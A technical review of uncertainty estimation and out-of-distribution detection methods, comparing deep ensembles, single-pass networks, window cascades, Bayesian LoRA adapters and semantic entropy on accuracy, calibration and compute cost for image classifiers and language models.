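|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout | 90.2% | 0.784 ± 0.039 | 0.854 ± 0.006 | 59.9 |
| Deep ensemble, 5 members | 92.6% | 0.848 ± 0.014 | 0.892 ± 0.002 | 34.9 |
| Basic evidential network | 88.5% | 0.823 ± 0.012 | 0.871 ± 0.003 | 12.5 |
| MoDEX | 92.5% | 0.916 ± 0.004 | 0.893 ± 0.003 | 13.9 |

MoDEX detected SVHN clearly better than the ensemble did, in 40% of the ensemble's time. The two tied on CIFAR-100, whose images look much more like CIFAR-10. The ensemble was slightly better at identifying its own mistakes on in-distribution images (0.993 against 0.992).

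AUPR depends on the mix of images as well as on the detector. A random score would have an AUPR of about 0.28 with 10,000 CIFAR-10 images and 26,032 SVHN images, but 0.5 with equal numbers of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 images. The two columns are therefore not comparable with each other or with the AUROCs above. Yoon and Kim also report AUROCs of 0.940 and 0.875 for MoDEX, but none for the ensemble. They don't specify which score they computed from the ensemble's predictions, although the choice of score can matter as much as the method.

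MoDEX also relies on the two loss terms that guide ω and τ. Without them, its AUPR on SVHN fell to 0.795 and varied widely between runs (standard deviation 0.114). Spectral normalisation probably does little to prevent feature collapse here, because VGG-16 lacks the residual connections that would provide a lower bound on the distance between features.

Simpler single-pass methods can detect OOD data just as well. Yoon and Kim tested DDU and MoDEX on ambiguous handwritten digits with very uneven class sizes, using Fashion-MNIST as the OOD data. DDU had an AUPR of 0.988 ± 0.004 and MoDEX 0.989 ± 0.002, although MoDEX classified far more digits correctly (69% against 54%).

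Another example is HCM, which measures how far the length of its output direction is from one. If the network splits its output equally between two classes, giving the direction (0.5, 0.5), the length is 0.71 and the uncertainty is 0.29 times the predicted magnitude. Choi and colleagues found that ordinary training pushed the outputs too strongly towards single classes, so they added blended images with blended labels to the training data. HCM then averaged an AUROC of 0.894 over six OOD datasets, compared with 0.910 for nearest neighbours (KNN), which needs no special training.

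### Detecting a change without predicting errors

Postels and colleagues question whether good OOD detection makes these methods practical. They tested SNGP, DDU and two related methods, DUQ and MIR, against Monte Carlo dropout and deep ensembles. DUQ measures distance to a learned centre for each class, and MIR makes the features retain enough information to reconstruct the input. The tests used increasingly corrupted images and driving scenes, including simulated ones in which conditions changed gradually.

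They found that the single-pass methods detected OOD data well, but that many were poorly calibrated under these shifts, meaning that their uncertainty didn't reliably rise as the network's predictions got worse. Postels and colleagues point out that a method can detect OOD inputs well without taking the classifier's behaviour into account at all. A feature density has no direct connection to whether the classifier is right. Fog could move a street scene far from the training features while the network still labels the road correctly, and a subtler change could cause errors without moving the features much.

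Later work has not settled the objection. The 2022 SNGP paper argues for combining distance from the data with distance from the decision boundary, which at least ties the uncertainty to the prediction. Yoon and Kim tested whether MoDEX could separate corrupted CIFAR-10 images from clean ones, and its AUROC rose from 0.594 at the mildest corruption to 0.799 at the most severe. This shows that uncertainty increases with corruption, but not that it is highest on the images the network gets wrong. Gillis and Trappenberg say SNGP matches deep ensembles in calibration and OOD detection, but they repeat Postels and colleagues' caution that the reliability of single-pass estimates depends on the architecture and training. They also note that a single network cannot represent the differences between separately trained solutions.

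How much this matters depends on what the system does with a flagged input. A density estimate from one forward pass may be enough if the system must reject objects from new classes, but if it must decide whether to trust its label for a foggy scene, the same estimate could lead it to reject many correct predictions.

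## Can the extra computation go only to the inputs that need it?

Ensembles and single-pass methods each use a fixed amount of computation per input. A cascade runs one network on every input and a second only if the first network's output leaves the decision in doubt.

Wang, Kondratyuk and colleagues (2020), in *Wisdom of Committees*, sped up accurate image classifiers with cascades that average the logits of the networks run so far and stop once the top class probability reaches a threshold. One cascade, built from an EfficientNet-B3 and three larger B5s, matched the ImageNet accuracy of the much larger B7 with 5.4 times fewer FLOPs on average. It stopped after the B3 for 67.3% of images and ran all four networks for 5.5%.

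### The average cost

Suppose the first member costs c₁ per input, the second costs c₂, and the cascade passes on a fraction p of inputs. An input that stops early costs c₁, and one that goes on costs c₁ + c₂, so the average cost is

(1 − p)c₁ + p(c₁ + c₂) = c₁ + p·c₂

*Conformal Cascade* (2026) gives an example in which the first model uses 1 unit of compute per input, the second uses 2.7, and 20% of inputs go on to the second. The average is 1.54 units per input, 43% less than running the second model on everything. If the fraction of inputs that go on, p, rose above 1 − c₁/c₂ (63% here), where c₁ and c₂ are the two models' compute per input, running the second model alone would use less compute. In a cascade of two ensemble members that use equal compute, the average is 1 + p forward passes. Each further stage adds its own compute multiplied by the fraction of inputs that reach it.

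An input that goes through every stage takes as much computation as the full ensemble, so the worst case can be far above the average. Another of Wang and colleagues' cascades matched EfficientNet-B6 with an average of 4.1 billion FLOPs, compared with 19.1 billion for B6, but it needed 25.9 billion for some images. When they limited the worst case while choosing the networks, the maximum fell to 15.0 billion and the average rose only to 4.2 billion.

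### Uncertain inputs and undecided ones

The usual rule sends every low-confidence input to a second network. This is reasonable when the goal is accuracy, because those predictions are the most likely to be wrong and the second network may correct them. *CADS* (2026), a more recent image-classification cascade, measures uncertainty partly by how many classes remain plausible, but it is also designed to predict the correct class.

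Out-of-distribution detection decides whether to reject an input by comparing its uncertainty score with a threshold τ. When the score is far above τ, the decision to reject is clear even though the input's class is very uncertain.

Suppose τ is 0.6, the final score is the average of two members' scores, and the difference between those scores is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.2. If the first member scores an input at 0.62, there is a 42% chance that the second scores it below 0.58 and reverses the rejection. If the first scores it at 0.95, the second would have to score it below 0.25, and the chance of that is 0.02%. The usual rule runs the second member on both inputs. It also reaches inputs just below τ last, although a second pass is about as likely to change the decision for them as for inputs just above τ.

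The amount of waste depends on τ. In selective classification, a single ResNet-50 can answer for 54.2% of ImageNet images at a 5% error rate, so the other 45.8% score above τ. The usual rule passes on the most uncertain images first, so it goes through nearly all of that 45.8% before it reaches the images closest to τ. Xia and Bouganis saw this effect with two EfficientNet-B2s. As they passed on more images, accuracy rose quickly, but coverage at 5% risk barely moved until the exit threshold reached τ. In OOD detection with 95% of ID inputs accepted, only 5% of ID inputs score above τ, so most of the waste comes from OOD inputs with extreme scores.

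### The window rule

Xia and Bouganis therefore run the second member only when the first score falls in a window [t₁, t₂] around τ. For an ensemble of two, the procedure is:

1. Run the first member on held-out ID images and find the τ that meets the target, such as accepting 95% of them.
2. Choose t₁ and t₂ so that the window holds a set share of these images on each side of τ, such as 10%.
3. Run the whole cascade on the held-out images and find a new τ from the final scores.
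4. For each new input, run the first member and compute the score. If it is outside the window, stop and keep it.
5. If it is inside, run the second member and recompute the score from both members' outputs.
6. Reject the input if its final score is above the new τ.

In a larger ensemble, every member except the last has its own window. Scores from different stages must be on the same scale, because one final threshold applies to all of them. Using the same type of score at every stage was enough in these experiments, but Xia and Bouganis do not expect the method to work if one stage uses energy and another uses the top class probability.

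They used the same 10% on each side in their main tests and left optimising the window for later work. Optimisation gets harder with several stages, because each stage's thresholds change which inputs reach the next. *CascadeFilter* (2026), which covers a different kind of filtering, gives an example with three stages that cost 1, 3 and 20. A record has a confidence of 0.85 at the first stage and 0.90 at the second. With thresholds of 0.80 and 0.85, it stops at the first stage and costs 1. Raising the first threshold to 0.90 sends it to the second stage, for a total of 4. Also raising the second threshold to 0.95 sends it to the third stage, for a total of 24. *CascadeFilter* therefore evaluates complete pairs of thresholds instead of tuning each one separately.

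### Results on ResNet-50

Passing 20% of images to a second ResNet-50 raises the average computation per image from 4.09 billion MACs to 4.09 + 0.2 × 4.09 = 4.91 billion. The table shows selective classification on ImageNet, with the same hardware and batch sizes as the earlier ResNet-50 comparison.

| Method | MACs per image | Coverage at 5% risk | Risk at 80% coverage | GPU throughput | Mean CPU latency |
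|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 4.09 billion | 54.2% | 12.9% | 826 images/s | 39.7 ms |
| Window cascade | 4.91 billion | 57.0% | 11.9% | 687 images/s | 50.6 ms |
| Deep ensemble, 2 members | 8.18 billion | 57.5% | 11.7% | 439 images/s | 84.2 ms |
| Packed Ensemble | 9.29 billion | 53.7% | 12.7% | 335 images/s | 67.6 ms |

The cascade achieved 2.8 of the full ensemble's 3.3 percentage point gain in coverage, using a fifth of the extra computation. Most of this benefit comes from choosing the right images to run through the ensemble. Running it on a random 20% of images would also average 4.91 billion MACs, but coverage would be only about 54.9%.

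GPU time per image rose by 20%, as expected from the MAC count, and mean CPU latency rose by 27%. That mean covers both images that stop early, which take about 40 ms, and images that go on, which take about 84 ms. The cascade would therefore exceed a strict limit of 70 ms per image on roughly a fifth of images.

### When OOD inputs fill the window

For OOD detection, Xia and Bouganis tested the cascades on equal numbers of ID and OOD images. Most did at least as well as single networks that used a similar amount of computation, but some did worse, which Xia and Bouganis attribute to many OOD images falling inside the window.

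Their appendix gives figures for two EfficientNet-B2s with Openimage-O as the OOD data and τ set to accept 95% of ID images. The window held 10% of ID images below τ and the remaining 5% above it, so 15% of ID images went on. But about half of the mixed data went on, which means that about 85% of the OOD images did. If a fraction q of inputs are OOD, the average number of passes is therefore

1 + 0.15(1 − q) + 0.85q

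This gives 1.15 passes per image with no OOD inputs, 1.16 if 1% are OOD, 1.5 if half are and 1.85 if all are. Rare OOD inputs barely slow the cascade, but moving a camera to unfamiliar surroundings could overload a computer that can run only 1.2 passes per image.

Xia and Bouganis propose an adjusted window that holds 10% of all incoming inputs on each side of τ, instead of 10% of ID inputs. This requires the first member's scores on the incoming data, but no labels. For a stored archive, the system can run the first member on everything, compute the percentiles and pass on the images inside the window. For a live stream, it has to maintain running statistics, which will lag behind a sudden change. With adjusted windows, the cascades matched or beat single networks in every OOD test.

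The adjustment keeps the computation roughly fixed by narrowing the range of scores that get a second pass, which could weaken detection when OOD inputs are common. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) tested different widths for this range in a cascade that detects jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a language model's safety rules. Widening the range from 0.05 to 0.15 on each side of the decision boundary changed F1 (a combination of precision and recall) by at most 0.002 on familiar kinds of prompt, but raised it from 0.478 to 0.573 on OOD prompts.

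*Beyond Greedy Exits* (Bajpai and Hanawal, 2025) also adjusts exit thresholds during use without labels. Its system tries different thresholds and learns which ones give reliable predictions without needless computation. It targets prediction quality rather than detection, so it does not replace a window around a detection threshold.

### When too few inputs go on

Unfamiliar data can also make a cascade faster and less accurate. *Accuracy and Robustness of Model Cascades Under Data Perturbations* (Mitra, Kushwaha and Bießmann, 2026) tested a small network that passes an image to ResNet-18 when its top class probability is below 0.7. As CIFAR-10 images gradually deteriorated, the share passed on fell from 0.505 to between 0.34 and 0.39, and accuracy fell from 0.922 to between 0.80 and 0.85. The small network was too confident on degraded images, so it kept many that ResNet-18 should have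 handled.

A window cascade has the same weakness. If the first member gives an OOD input a score well below t₁, the system accepts the input without running the second member, which might have given it a high score.

The average-cost formula also casts doubt on the tenfold cut in emissions that Mitra and colleagues report for CIFAR-100. Their cascade passed 78.7% of undistorted images on to ResNet-18, so its emissions should be at least 78.7% of those of ResNet-18 alone. They list about 10%, which is less than their figure for the small network, although the cascade runs that network on every image.

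### Placing a cascade on a frontier

AUROC is a poor measure of a window cascade because it covers every threshold, while the cascade improves scores only near one threshold. Suppose the window holds 10% of ID inputs and 30% of OOD inputs. Then in 0.9 × 0.7 = 63% of ID-OOD pairs, neither input reaches the second member, so the cascade cannot change their order. Xia and Bouganis show the same effect in selective classification with two EfficientNet-B2s. Near the target of 5% risk, the cascade matched the full ensemble with 1.23 billion MACs instead of 2.05 billion. Further from the target, its results approached those of the single network.

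A fairer plot shows the error rate at the chosen threshold, such as FPR@95, against average compute per input. Widening the window from zero until it includes every score traces a curve from the single network to the full ensemble. A different target, such as accepting 80% of ID inputs, needs different windows and so its own curve. The plot should also be labeled with the share of OOD inputs, since the EfficientNet cascade above needs 1.15 passes on average when there are none and 1.5 when they make up half the inputs. If the system has a deadline, worst-case compute is more useful than the average.

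Straight lines between points are justified on a plot of error rate against average cost. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a cascade that detects requests for help with cyberattacks. It runs a classifier that needs little compute, then sends uncertain cases to a language model. If the cascade picks between two threshold settings at random for each request, with equal probability, its average cost and expected error rate both lie halfway between those of the two settings. Straight lines are not justified for AUROC, because randomly mixing two sets of scores does not average their AUROCs.

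More computation does not always reduce errors in these mixed cascades. In the Gemini tests, error was lowest when only some requests went to the language model, although the error bars were wide. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) found that accuracy on three types of error peaked when the first model passed on 20–30% of inputs, and declined when it passed on more. A later model can overturn correct decisions as well as wrong ones, so an engineer should test the full range of window widths.

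McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, sent a language model only the conversations whose first-stage scores were closest to the median. This worked more consistently than sending those with the highest or lowest scores. For one language model, sending 40% of conversations gave the same AUROC as running that model alone on all of them. AUROC suits this test better than a single-threshold metric because the system averages the first-stage and language-model scores over a wide middle range and does not target one threshold.

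### Early exits and weak first stages

A cascade can also run inside a single early-exit network, which has classifiers attached to intermediate layers. Each later stage builds on the features already computed. Xia and Bouganis applied the window rule to MSDNet, an early-exit network, and it again improved coverage at 5% risk with less extra computation than the usual rule.

*Neural Bayesian Sequential Routing* (2026) reports that nearly 90% of CIFAR-10 images could exit early with accuracy unchanged at 96.74%. This may be weak evidence for the exit rule, because accuracy stayed flat at every exit threshold tested. The deeper stage added almost nothing to accuracy, so even a poor exit rule might have looked efficient.

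Stopping at an earlier layer can improve detection. Zhou and Akoglu (2026), in *When Less Compute Is More*, studied pretrained models that find outliers in tables by comparing each row with example rows. Deeper layers relied more on the most similar examples, which made outliers look normal if the examples also contained outliers. Using the best layer for each dataset improved detection by 4.7–7.3% on average, but finding that layer required the correct labels. A learned rule that needed no labels at test time achieved up to 45% of the gain and ran up to 1.8 times faster. The rule chooses one depth for a whole dataset, so it does not direct extra computation to individual inputs.

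Cascades work badly if the first stage ranks inputs poorly. *WebOverlay* (2026) tested a low-compute screen in front of a model that detects pop-ups and other overlays on web pages. Reducing the main model's work by 11% lost 5% of the overlays, and reducing it by 37% lost 21%. For OOD detection, a stronger single-pass method could be a better first stage. Xia and Bouganis point out that methods such as SNGP can form ensembles and run in a window cascade, but their experiments used only ordinary networks.

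## What does the trade-off look like for language models?

Even without an uncertainty method, a language model needs one forward pass for each token (a word or piece of a word) it writes. In each pass, it processes the text so far, gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, picks one and adds it to the text. Each new token takes roughly one multiply-accumulate operation (MAC) per weight. A model with 8 billion weights therefore needs about 8 billion MACs per token, about twice as many as ResNet-50 needs for an image, so a 200-token answer takes as much computation as about 390 images.

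Some methods that were only slow on images become impractical at this scale. At 16 bits per weight, five copies of such a model take 80 GB, which is all the memory on the larger version of the A100. Linearised Laplace needs a backward pass for every output, and the Llama 3 models have about 128,000 outputs, one for each token in their vocabulary. Ensemble members fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights also tend to make similar errors, which reduces the benefit of running several.

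The probability of a whole answer y to a prompt x is a product over its tokens:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

An uncertainty method has to combine scores from all these steps. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four sources of variation in the answer: the input, the weights, the token probabilities, and decoding, the procedure that turns those probabilities into text. Posterior samples vary the weights, while many methods designed for language models vary the decoding.

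Deciding which inputs are out of distribution is also hard. CIFAR-10 contains no house numbers, but training data drawn from much of the web probably includes most common kinds of text. Researchers usually define OOD relative to a smaller dataset, such as the questions they used for fine-tuning. For example, they might fine-tune a model on elementary science questions and test it on college physics. One of the listed options is still correct, so this is distribution shift in the sense used above, and most papers measure calibration instead of detection.

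### Random adapters

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a common way to fine-tune large models. It freezes a pretrained weight matrix W₀ and learns a small correction:

W = W₀ + BA

If W₀ is 4,096 by 4,096, B could be 4,096 by 8 and A could be 8 by 4,096. This adapter has 65,536 weights, compared with 16.8 million in W₀. After training, an engineer can add BA to W₀, and the model then runs as fast as it did before fine-tuning.

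A Bayesian adapter replaces the fixed matrices B and A with a distribution over their values. Each draw, combined with W₀, gives one posterior sample of the fine-tuned model. The samples take little storage because they share W₀, but each still needs its own forward pass, as with other sampled networks. Because the pretrained weights are treated as certain, the distribution covers only uncertainty about the fine-tuning update.

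Existing methods make different parts of the adapter random. BLoB puts a Gaussian on each entry of A, TFB adds Gaussian noise to a finished adapter, and C-LoRA makes the noise depend on the input. Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Sparse Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Model Uncertainty Estimation*, introduce DALorRA, which switches parts of the adapter on and off. The product BA is a sum of r pieces, each made from one column of B and one row of A. DALorRA multiplies each piece by a random switch zⱼ, which is 0 or 1:

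BDA = z₁b₁a₁ + z₂b₂a₂ + … + zᵣbᵣaᵣ

Training sets how often each switch is on. For Llama-3.1-8B, which has 8 billion parameters, the switches add 520 parameters to the adapter's 4.5 million.

*Bayesian-LoRA* (Lin, Guan and colleagues, 2026) generates A from a much smaller random matrix U, which is 9 by 9 in the main tests. Learned matrices expand U to the shape of A, and the method generates B the same way from a second small matrix. Ordinary LoRA is the special case in which the distribution shrinks to a point.

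### Time, memory and calibration

With two samples, Bayesian-LoRA took 1.516 times as long as ordinary LoRA on Llama-2-7B, and with four it took 2.790 times as long. The third and fourth samples each added, on average, about 0.64 of the time of an ordinary LoRA pass. Monte Carlo dropout with four passes took about four times as long as LoRA. Running Bayesian-LoRA's samples together in a batch might explain why it was faster than dropout.

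Implementation clearly affects these ratios. Lin and colleagues measured BLoB at 6.3 times LoRA's time for four samples, or about 1.6 normal passes per sample. Zhang and colleagues measured it at about 10 times for ten samples, or about 1.0 normal pass per sample.

The memory figures cover training only. Bayesian-LoRA's peak memory was 1.003 times that of LoRA, compared with about 3 times for an ensemble of three. Training the ensemble members one after another would avoid most of that increase. Bayesian-LoRA also took 1.229 times as long to train as LoRA.

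Both papers measure calibration with the expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy across 15 groups of predictions sorted by confidence. Lower is better. The table averages the ECEs that Lin and colleagues report, in percentage points. The first ECE column covers six multiple-choice or yes/no benchmarks, with a separate adapter for each. For the shifted tests, Lin and colleagues fine-tuned on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions. The small shifts are two other sets of science questions, and the large ones are exam questions on computer science, engineering, law and health. Temperature scaling divides all the logits by one number, so it needs no extra passes.

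| Method | Time relative to LoRA | ECE, six benchmarks | ECE, small shifts | ECE, large shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 1 | 18.0 | 19.0 | 35.5 |
| Temperature scaling | about 1 | 6.4 | 7.9 | 18.2 |
| Last-layer Laplace | 1.9 | 5.4 | 18.1 | 34.3 |
| Bayesian-LoRA, 4 samples | 2.8 | 5.0 | 6.7 | 15.2 |
| Monte Carlo dropout, 4 passes | 4 | 17.3 | 18.5 | 35.0 |
| Laplace on all adapter weights | 4.4 | 4.8 | 4.3 | 17.2 |

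Temperature scaling provides most of the improvement for almost no computation. Under large shifts, only temperature scaling and Bayesian-LoRA are on the frontier. The 3-point gap between them is uncertain because temperature scaling's ECE had a standard deviation of 5 to 6 points across seeds. Bayesian-LoRA had the best ECE on two of the six benchmarks. Its largest gain was on the small version of WinoGrande (pronoun puzzles, 640 training questions), where ECE fell from 30.8 to 4.9.

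The distribution seems to cause the gain over plain LoRA. When Lin and colleagues shrank the distribution almost to a point, ECE on OpenBookQA rose from 5.7 to 9.8, the same as for LoRA.

All the Bayesian-LoRA results in the table use four samples, so they do not show how well the method performs at 1.5 times the computing time. The evidence for two samples comes from predicting Wikipedia text, where ECE fell only from 1.48 to 1.41.

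Temperature scaling helped less on larger models solving mathematics problems. On Qwen2.5-14B, it lowered ECE from 12.2 to 10.7, while Bayesian-LoRA with four samples lowered it to 5.8. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 30 billion parameters but uses about 3 billion per token, ECE was 9.0 for the plain model, 8.9 with temperature scaling and 6.3 with Bayesian-LoRA. The timing comparison covers neither model.

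### What one pass loses

A Bayesian adapter can also run once, with every random quantity set to its average. Suppose one component of a DALorRA adapter is switched on half the time, and adds 4 to the logit in a two-way choice when it is on. If the logit is otherwise zero, the model gives the favoured answer a probability of 0.50 with the switch off and 0.98 with it on, so the average over samples is 0.74. A single pass with the switch set to 0.5 adds 2 to the logit and gives 0.88. The single pass is more confident than the average over samples, and it provides no measure of disagreement between samples.

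Zhang and colleagues tested four Bayesian adapters on Llama-3.1-8B both ways. They used the same kinds of benchmark and again fine-tuned on OpenBookQA for the shifted tests, but they used college chemistry and physics as the large shifts. The table shows the average of their ECEs.

| Method | Six benchmarks: 10 samples | Six benchmarks: 1 pass | Small shifts: 10 samples | Small shifts: 1 pass | Large shifts: 10 samples | Large shifts: 1 pass |
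|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | | 12.1 | | 12.6 | | 35.4 |
| BLoB | 4.7 | 7.7 | 6.1 | 6.5 | 13.6 | 19.3 |
| TFB | 4.9 | 8.0 | 6.0 | 6.5 | 15.8 | 20.0 |
| C-LoRA | 8.9 | 11.0 | 6.3 | 7.7 | 28.4 | 20.0 |
| DALorRA | 4.1 | 7.4 | 5.0 | 6.6 | 15.0 | 19.0 |

With one pass, DALorRA kept about 59% of its improvement over LoRA on the six benchmarks and about 80% under both kinds of shift. Training with random switches evidently improves calibration even if the system never samples them at test time. A single pass took about as long as LoRA, while ten samples took 4.4 to 7.8 times as long, depending on the benchmark. On OpenBookQA, using an Nvidia A40, LoRA took roughly 0.1 seconds per question and ten DALorRA samples took roughly 0.7 seconds.

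C-LoRA's calibration under large shifts improved when it stopped sampling. This is surprising because averaging over samples usually reduces overconfidence, and the paper's discussion of the single-pass results does not explain it. The large-shift tests are small, with 100 chemistry questions and 102 physics questions. Dividing each test into fifteen confidence groups leaves about seven questions per group, so chance alone can produce large gaps between confidence and accuracy. DALorRA's chemistry accuracy fell from 50.0% to 44.3% with one pass, a difference of about six questions.

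BaLoRA (Coscia, Löwe and Welling, 2026) offers the same choice between one pass and sampling. Its tests on Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B report only accuracy, so they do not show how using one pass affects its uncertainty estimates.

Distillation is another way to avoid sampling. Zhang and colleagues note that distilling Bayesian language models, the subject of 2025 work by Vejendla and colleagues, requires training an additional student model. As with image classifiers, a student that copies only the averaged prediction would lose the information about disagreement.

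None of these adapter tests measures whether uncertainty separates familiar from unfamiliar questions. ECE measures calibration, which is a separate property, so the ECE results cannot substitute for the AUROCs in the image comparisons.

### Stored activations in a 3-billion-parameter model

GAPA, which measures how far an input's activations are from stored ones, has had a more direct test. Bergna and colleagues added it to LLaMA-3.2-3B without fine-tuning. They recorded about 12 million activations per chosen layer while the model processed Wikipedia articles from WikiText-103, then used k-means to reduce them to a smaller set. The task was to distinguish unseen WikiText passages from passages in OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. They removed start and end markers and stray spaces around punctuation because these could have revealed the source.

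The model read each passage without generating any text. At each position, the researchers used GAPA's logit variances to draw 512 random sets of logits for the 512 most likely tokens and computed the mutual information. They scored each passage by averaging this value over its positions.

For comparison, they rescaled all the model's logits by a single temperature and used the entropy as the score. They chose the temperature with the highest AUROC on the test data itself, which would be impossible in practice but shows the best any global rescaling could do. GAPA beat this limit once it had about 1,000 stored points. If each point has 3,072 numbers, the width of the model's hidden layers, 1,000 points take 12 MB at 32 bits per number, and the 100,000 used in another test take 1.2 GB. Using 50 neighbours for each input also helped. Later layers generally worked better, but performance dropped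 markedly in the middle of the network.

Last-layer Laplace did no better than chance. Bergna and colleagues found that its estimated curvature was close to zero. Without curvature, the covariance is just the prior covariance, so the variance depends on the length of the feature vector and contains no information about the WikiText training passages.

Bergna and colleagues note that OpenWebText is probably not OOD for LLaMA itself, which was most likely trained on similar pages. It is OOD only relative to the activations GAPA stored. The experiment therefore shows that GAPA can detect a change of text source, but not that it can detect text unfamiliar to LLaMA. The paper plots the AUROCs without listing them and gives no inference times for this model in its main text, so the result cannot yet be placed on a Pareto frontier.

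### Sampling answers

Semantic entropy keeps the weights fixed and samples several answers to the same question. It targets wrong answers, often called hallucinations, which can occur even on familiar questions. *HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) describes the version that follows.

1. Generate K answers, choosing tokens at random according to their probabilities.
2. Use a smaller entailment model, which judges whether one text implies another, to group answers that imply each other.
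3. Compute the entropy of the groups' shares of the answers.

Suppose a model gives five differently worded answers to a question about Australia's capital, and three mean Canberra while two mean Sydney. Their semantic entropy is 0.673 nats. Counting each wording as a separate answer would give 1.609 nats, the maximum for five answers, even if they all meant Canberra. If all five meant Sydney, the semantic entropy would be zero, so the method cannot catch an error that the model makes every time.

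Cherif compared six ways to detect wrong answers. Four models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters answered 50 questions from each of three datasets, for 600 answers in total. AUROC here measures how well a method separates wrong answers from correct ones. The table omits a method that uses a language model to judge the answers, which scored 0.510.

| Method | Extra passes | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment classifier | 0 | 0.584 |
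| Retrieval and entailment | 0 | 0.454 |
| Semantic entropy | 5 | 0.527 |
| Agreement between answers | 5 | 0.638 |
| Self-evaluation | 5 | 0.688 |

The frontier consists of the entailment classifier, with an AUROC of 0.584 and no extra passes, and self-evaluation, with an AUROC of 0.688 and five extra passes. In self-evaluation, the model rates its confidence in each claim it made. Semantic entropy is well below the frontier at 0.527. Cherif reversed its scores because correct answers had tended to score higher than wrong ones, and without the reversal its AUROC would be 0.473. Cherif suggests this happened because small models converge on common misconceptions when they are wrong, but both of semantic entropy's AUROCs are close enough to chance that the score may have carried little information about these models.

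A "pass" here means generating a whole response, which can take hundreds of forward passes. The count of zero excludes the entailment classifier's computation and, as Cherif describes it, the method also uses a language model to split each answer into claims. The formula for self-evaluation rates only one answer, so it is unclear why it should need five.

How Cherif combined the datasets also affects the frontier. The models got 93% of answers wrong on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, but only 2.5% on ARC-Challenge, which consists of school science questions. A score could therefore do well on the pooled answers partly by distinguishing between the datasets. Agreement between answers beat self-evaluation on two of the three datasets. When the results are averaged over combinations of model and dataset, agreement leads by 0.686 to 0.627 and would replace self-evaluation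 on the frontier. However, its win on ARC-Challenge rests on only five wrong answers.

Cherif also proposes sending easy questions to the entailment classifier and the rest to the five-pass methods, which would take about three passes on average. The AUROC given for this system, 0.634, is the average of the three methods' AUROCs, weighted by how many questions each would receive. That AUROC would make the system a third point on the frontier, but a combined system's AUROC can't be calculated this way and has to be measured directly.

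### Larger models and closed ones

Results from models this small may not carry over to larger ones. Ou and colleagues tested 21 methods on models from the Qwen3 and Llama 3.2 families and on the much larger DeepSeek-V3. Deg and EigV, which measure how similar sampled answers are to each other, performed best overall. Among the models with accessible internals, larger ones had lower uncertainty estimates, so a threshold set on a small model could accept too many answers from a larger one.

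In *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026) tested 46 uncertainty scores on three models with 7 or 13 billion parameters. The scores' link to hallucination was often weak and varied widely with the task and model. Some of the better scores ranked answers in much the same order but needed different amounts of computation, so an engineer may be able to use the faster one.

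Users of a closed model have fewer options because they cannot attach a Bayesian adapter or store the model's activations. They can still sample several answers and compare them, as Deg and EigV do, but sampling five 200-token answers means generating 1,000 tokens instead of 200.

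## Do the rankings hold when the test data or the network changes?

Uncertainty scores for language models changed rank across models and tasks. Scores for image classifiers also change rank, and researchers have run enough experiments to identify some of the causes.

### The same methods on four networks

In the CIFAR-10 and SVHN tests by Bergna and colleagues, the plain network's AUROC ranged from 0.876 on ResNet-20 to 0.924 on ResNet-56. This 0.048 difference is larger than any method's gain on any of the four networks, except VaLLA's on ResNet-20. The table shows how much each method raised or lowered the plain network's AUROC, for the eight methods with results on all four networks.

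| Method | ResNet-20 | ResNet-32 | ResNet-44 | ResNet-56 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VaLLA | +0.064 | +0.024 | +0.043 | +0.036 | +0.042 |
| GAPA | +0.031 | +0.017 | +0.046 | +0.029 | +0.031 |
| Sampled Laplace | +0.009 | −0.004 | +0.014 | +0.020 | +0.010 |
| SNGP | −0.001 | −0.019 | +0.016 | +0.016 | +0.003 |
| Gaussian process (subset) | −0.006 | −0.024 | +0.012 | +0.012 | −0.002 |
| Variational network | −0.011 | −0.024 | +0.005 | +0.005 | −0.006 |
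| Laplace, KFAC | +0.001 | −0.006 | −0.030 | −0.007 | −0.011 |
| Laplace, diagonal | −0.010 | −0.027 | −0.025 | −0.001 | −0.016 |

On ResNet-32, only GAPA and VaLLA detect out-of-distribution inputs better than the plain network. SNGP is on the Pareto frontier for ResNet-56, but on ResNet-32 it is worse at detection than the plain network and takes several times as long to run.

Much of this variation comes from the plain network, whose AUROC jumps at ResNet-32 and drops at ResNet-44. The AUROCs of SNGP, the variational network and the subset Gaussian process rise with every increase in depth. The experiment appears to have used one pretrained network per depth. If so, the effect of depth can't be separated from random variation between training runs.

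If we treat the four networks as a small sample, we can roughly estimate which differences would carry over to another ResNet. GAPA's gain over the plain network probably would, since it averages 0.031 with a standard error of 0.006. VaLLA's advantage over GAPA averages 0.011 with a standard error of 0.008, and GAPA was ahead on ResNet-44. VaLLA takes about a hundred times as long as GAPA, and we can't tell from these results whether it generally detects more.

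### Fifty-six versions of ResNet-50

Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, collected 56 ResNet-50s, which share the same architecture but were trained on ImageNet with different recipes, including data augmentation, contrastive learning and adversarial training, which uses images altered to fool the network. They tested 21 post-hoc detection methods on each network against eight OOD datasets in four categories: near, far, extreme (handwritten digits and pictures of clothing) and synthetic (artificial patterns that imitate faults such as sensor failure).

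They then used an analysis of variance to divide the variation in AUROC among its sources.

| Source of variation | Share |
|---|---|
| OOD category | 34.2% |
| Combination of network and method | 21.1% |
| Network | 9.7% |
| Method | 7.1% |
| Combination of method and OOD category | 5.3% |
| Combination of network and OOD category | 3.4% |
| Combination of all three | 8.7% |
| Unexplained | 10.6% |

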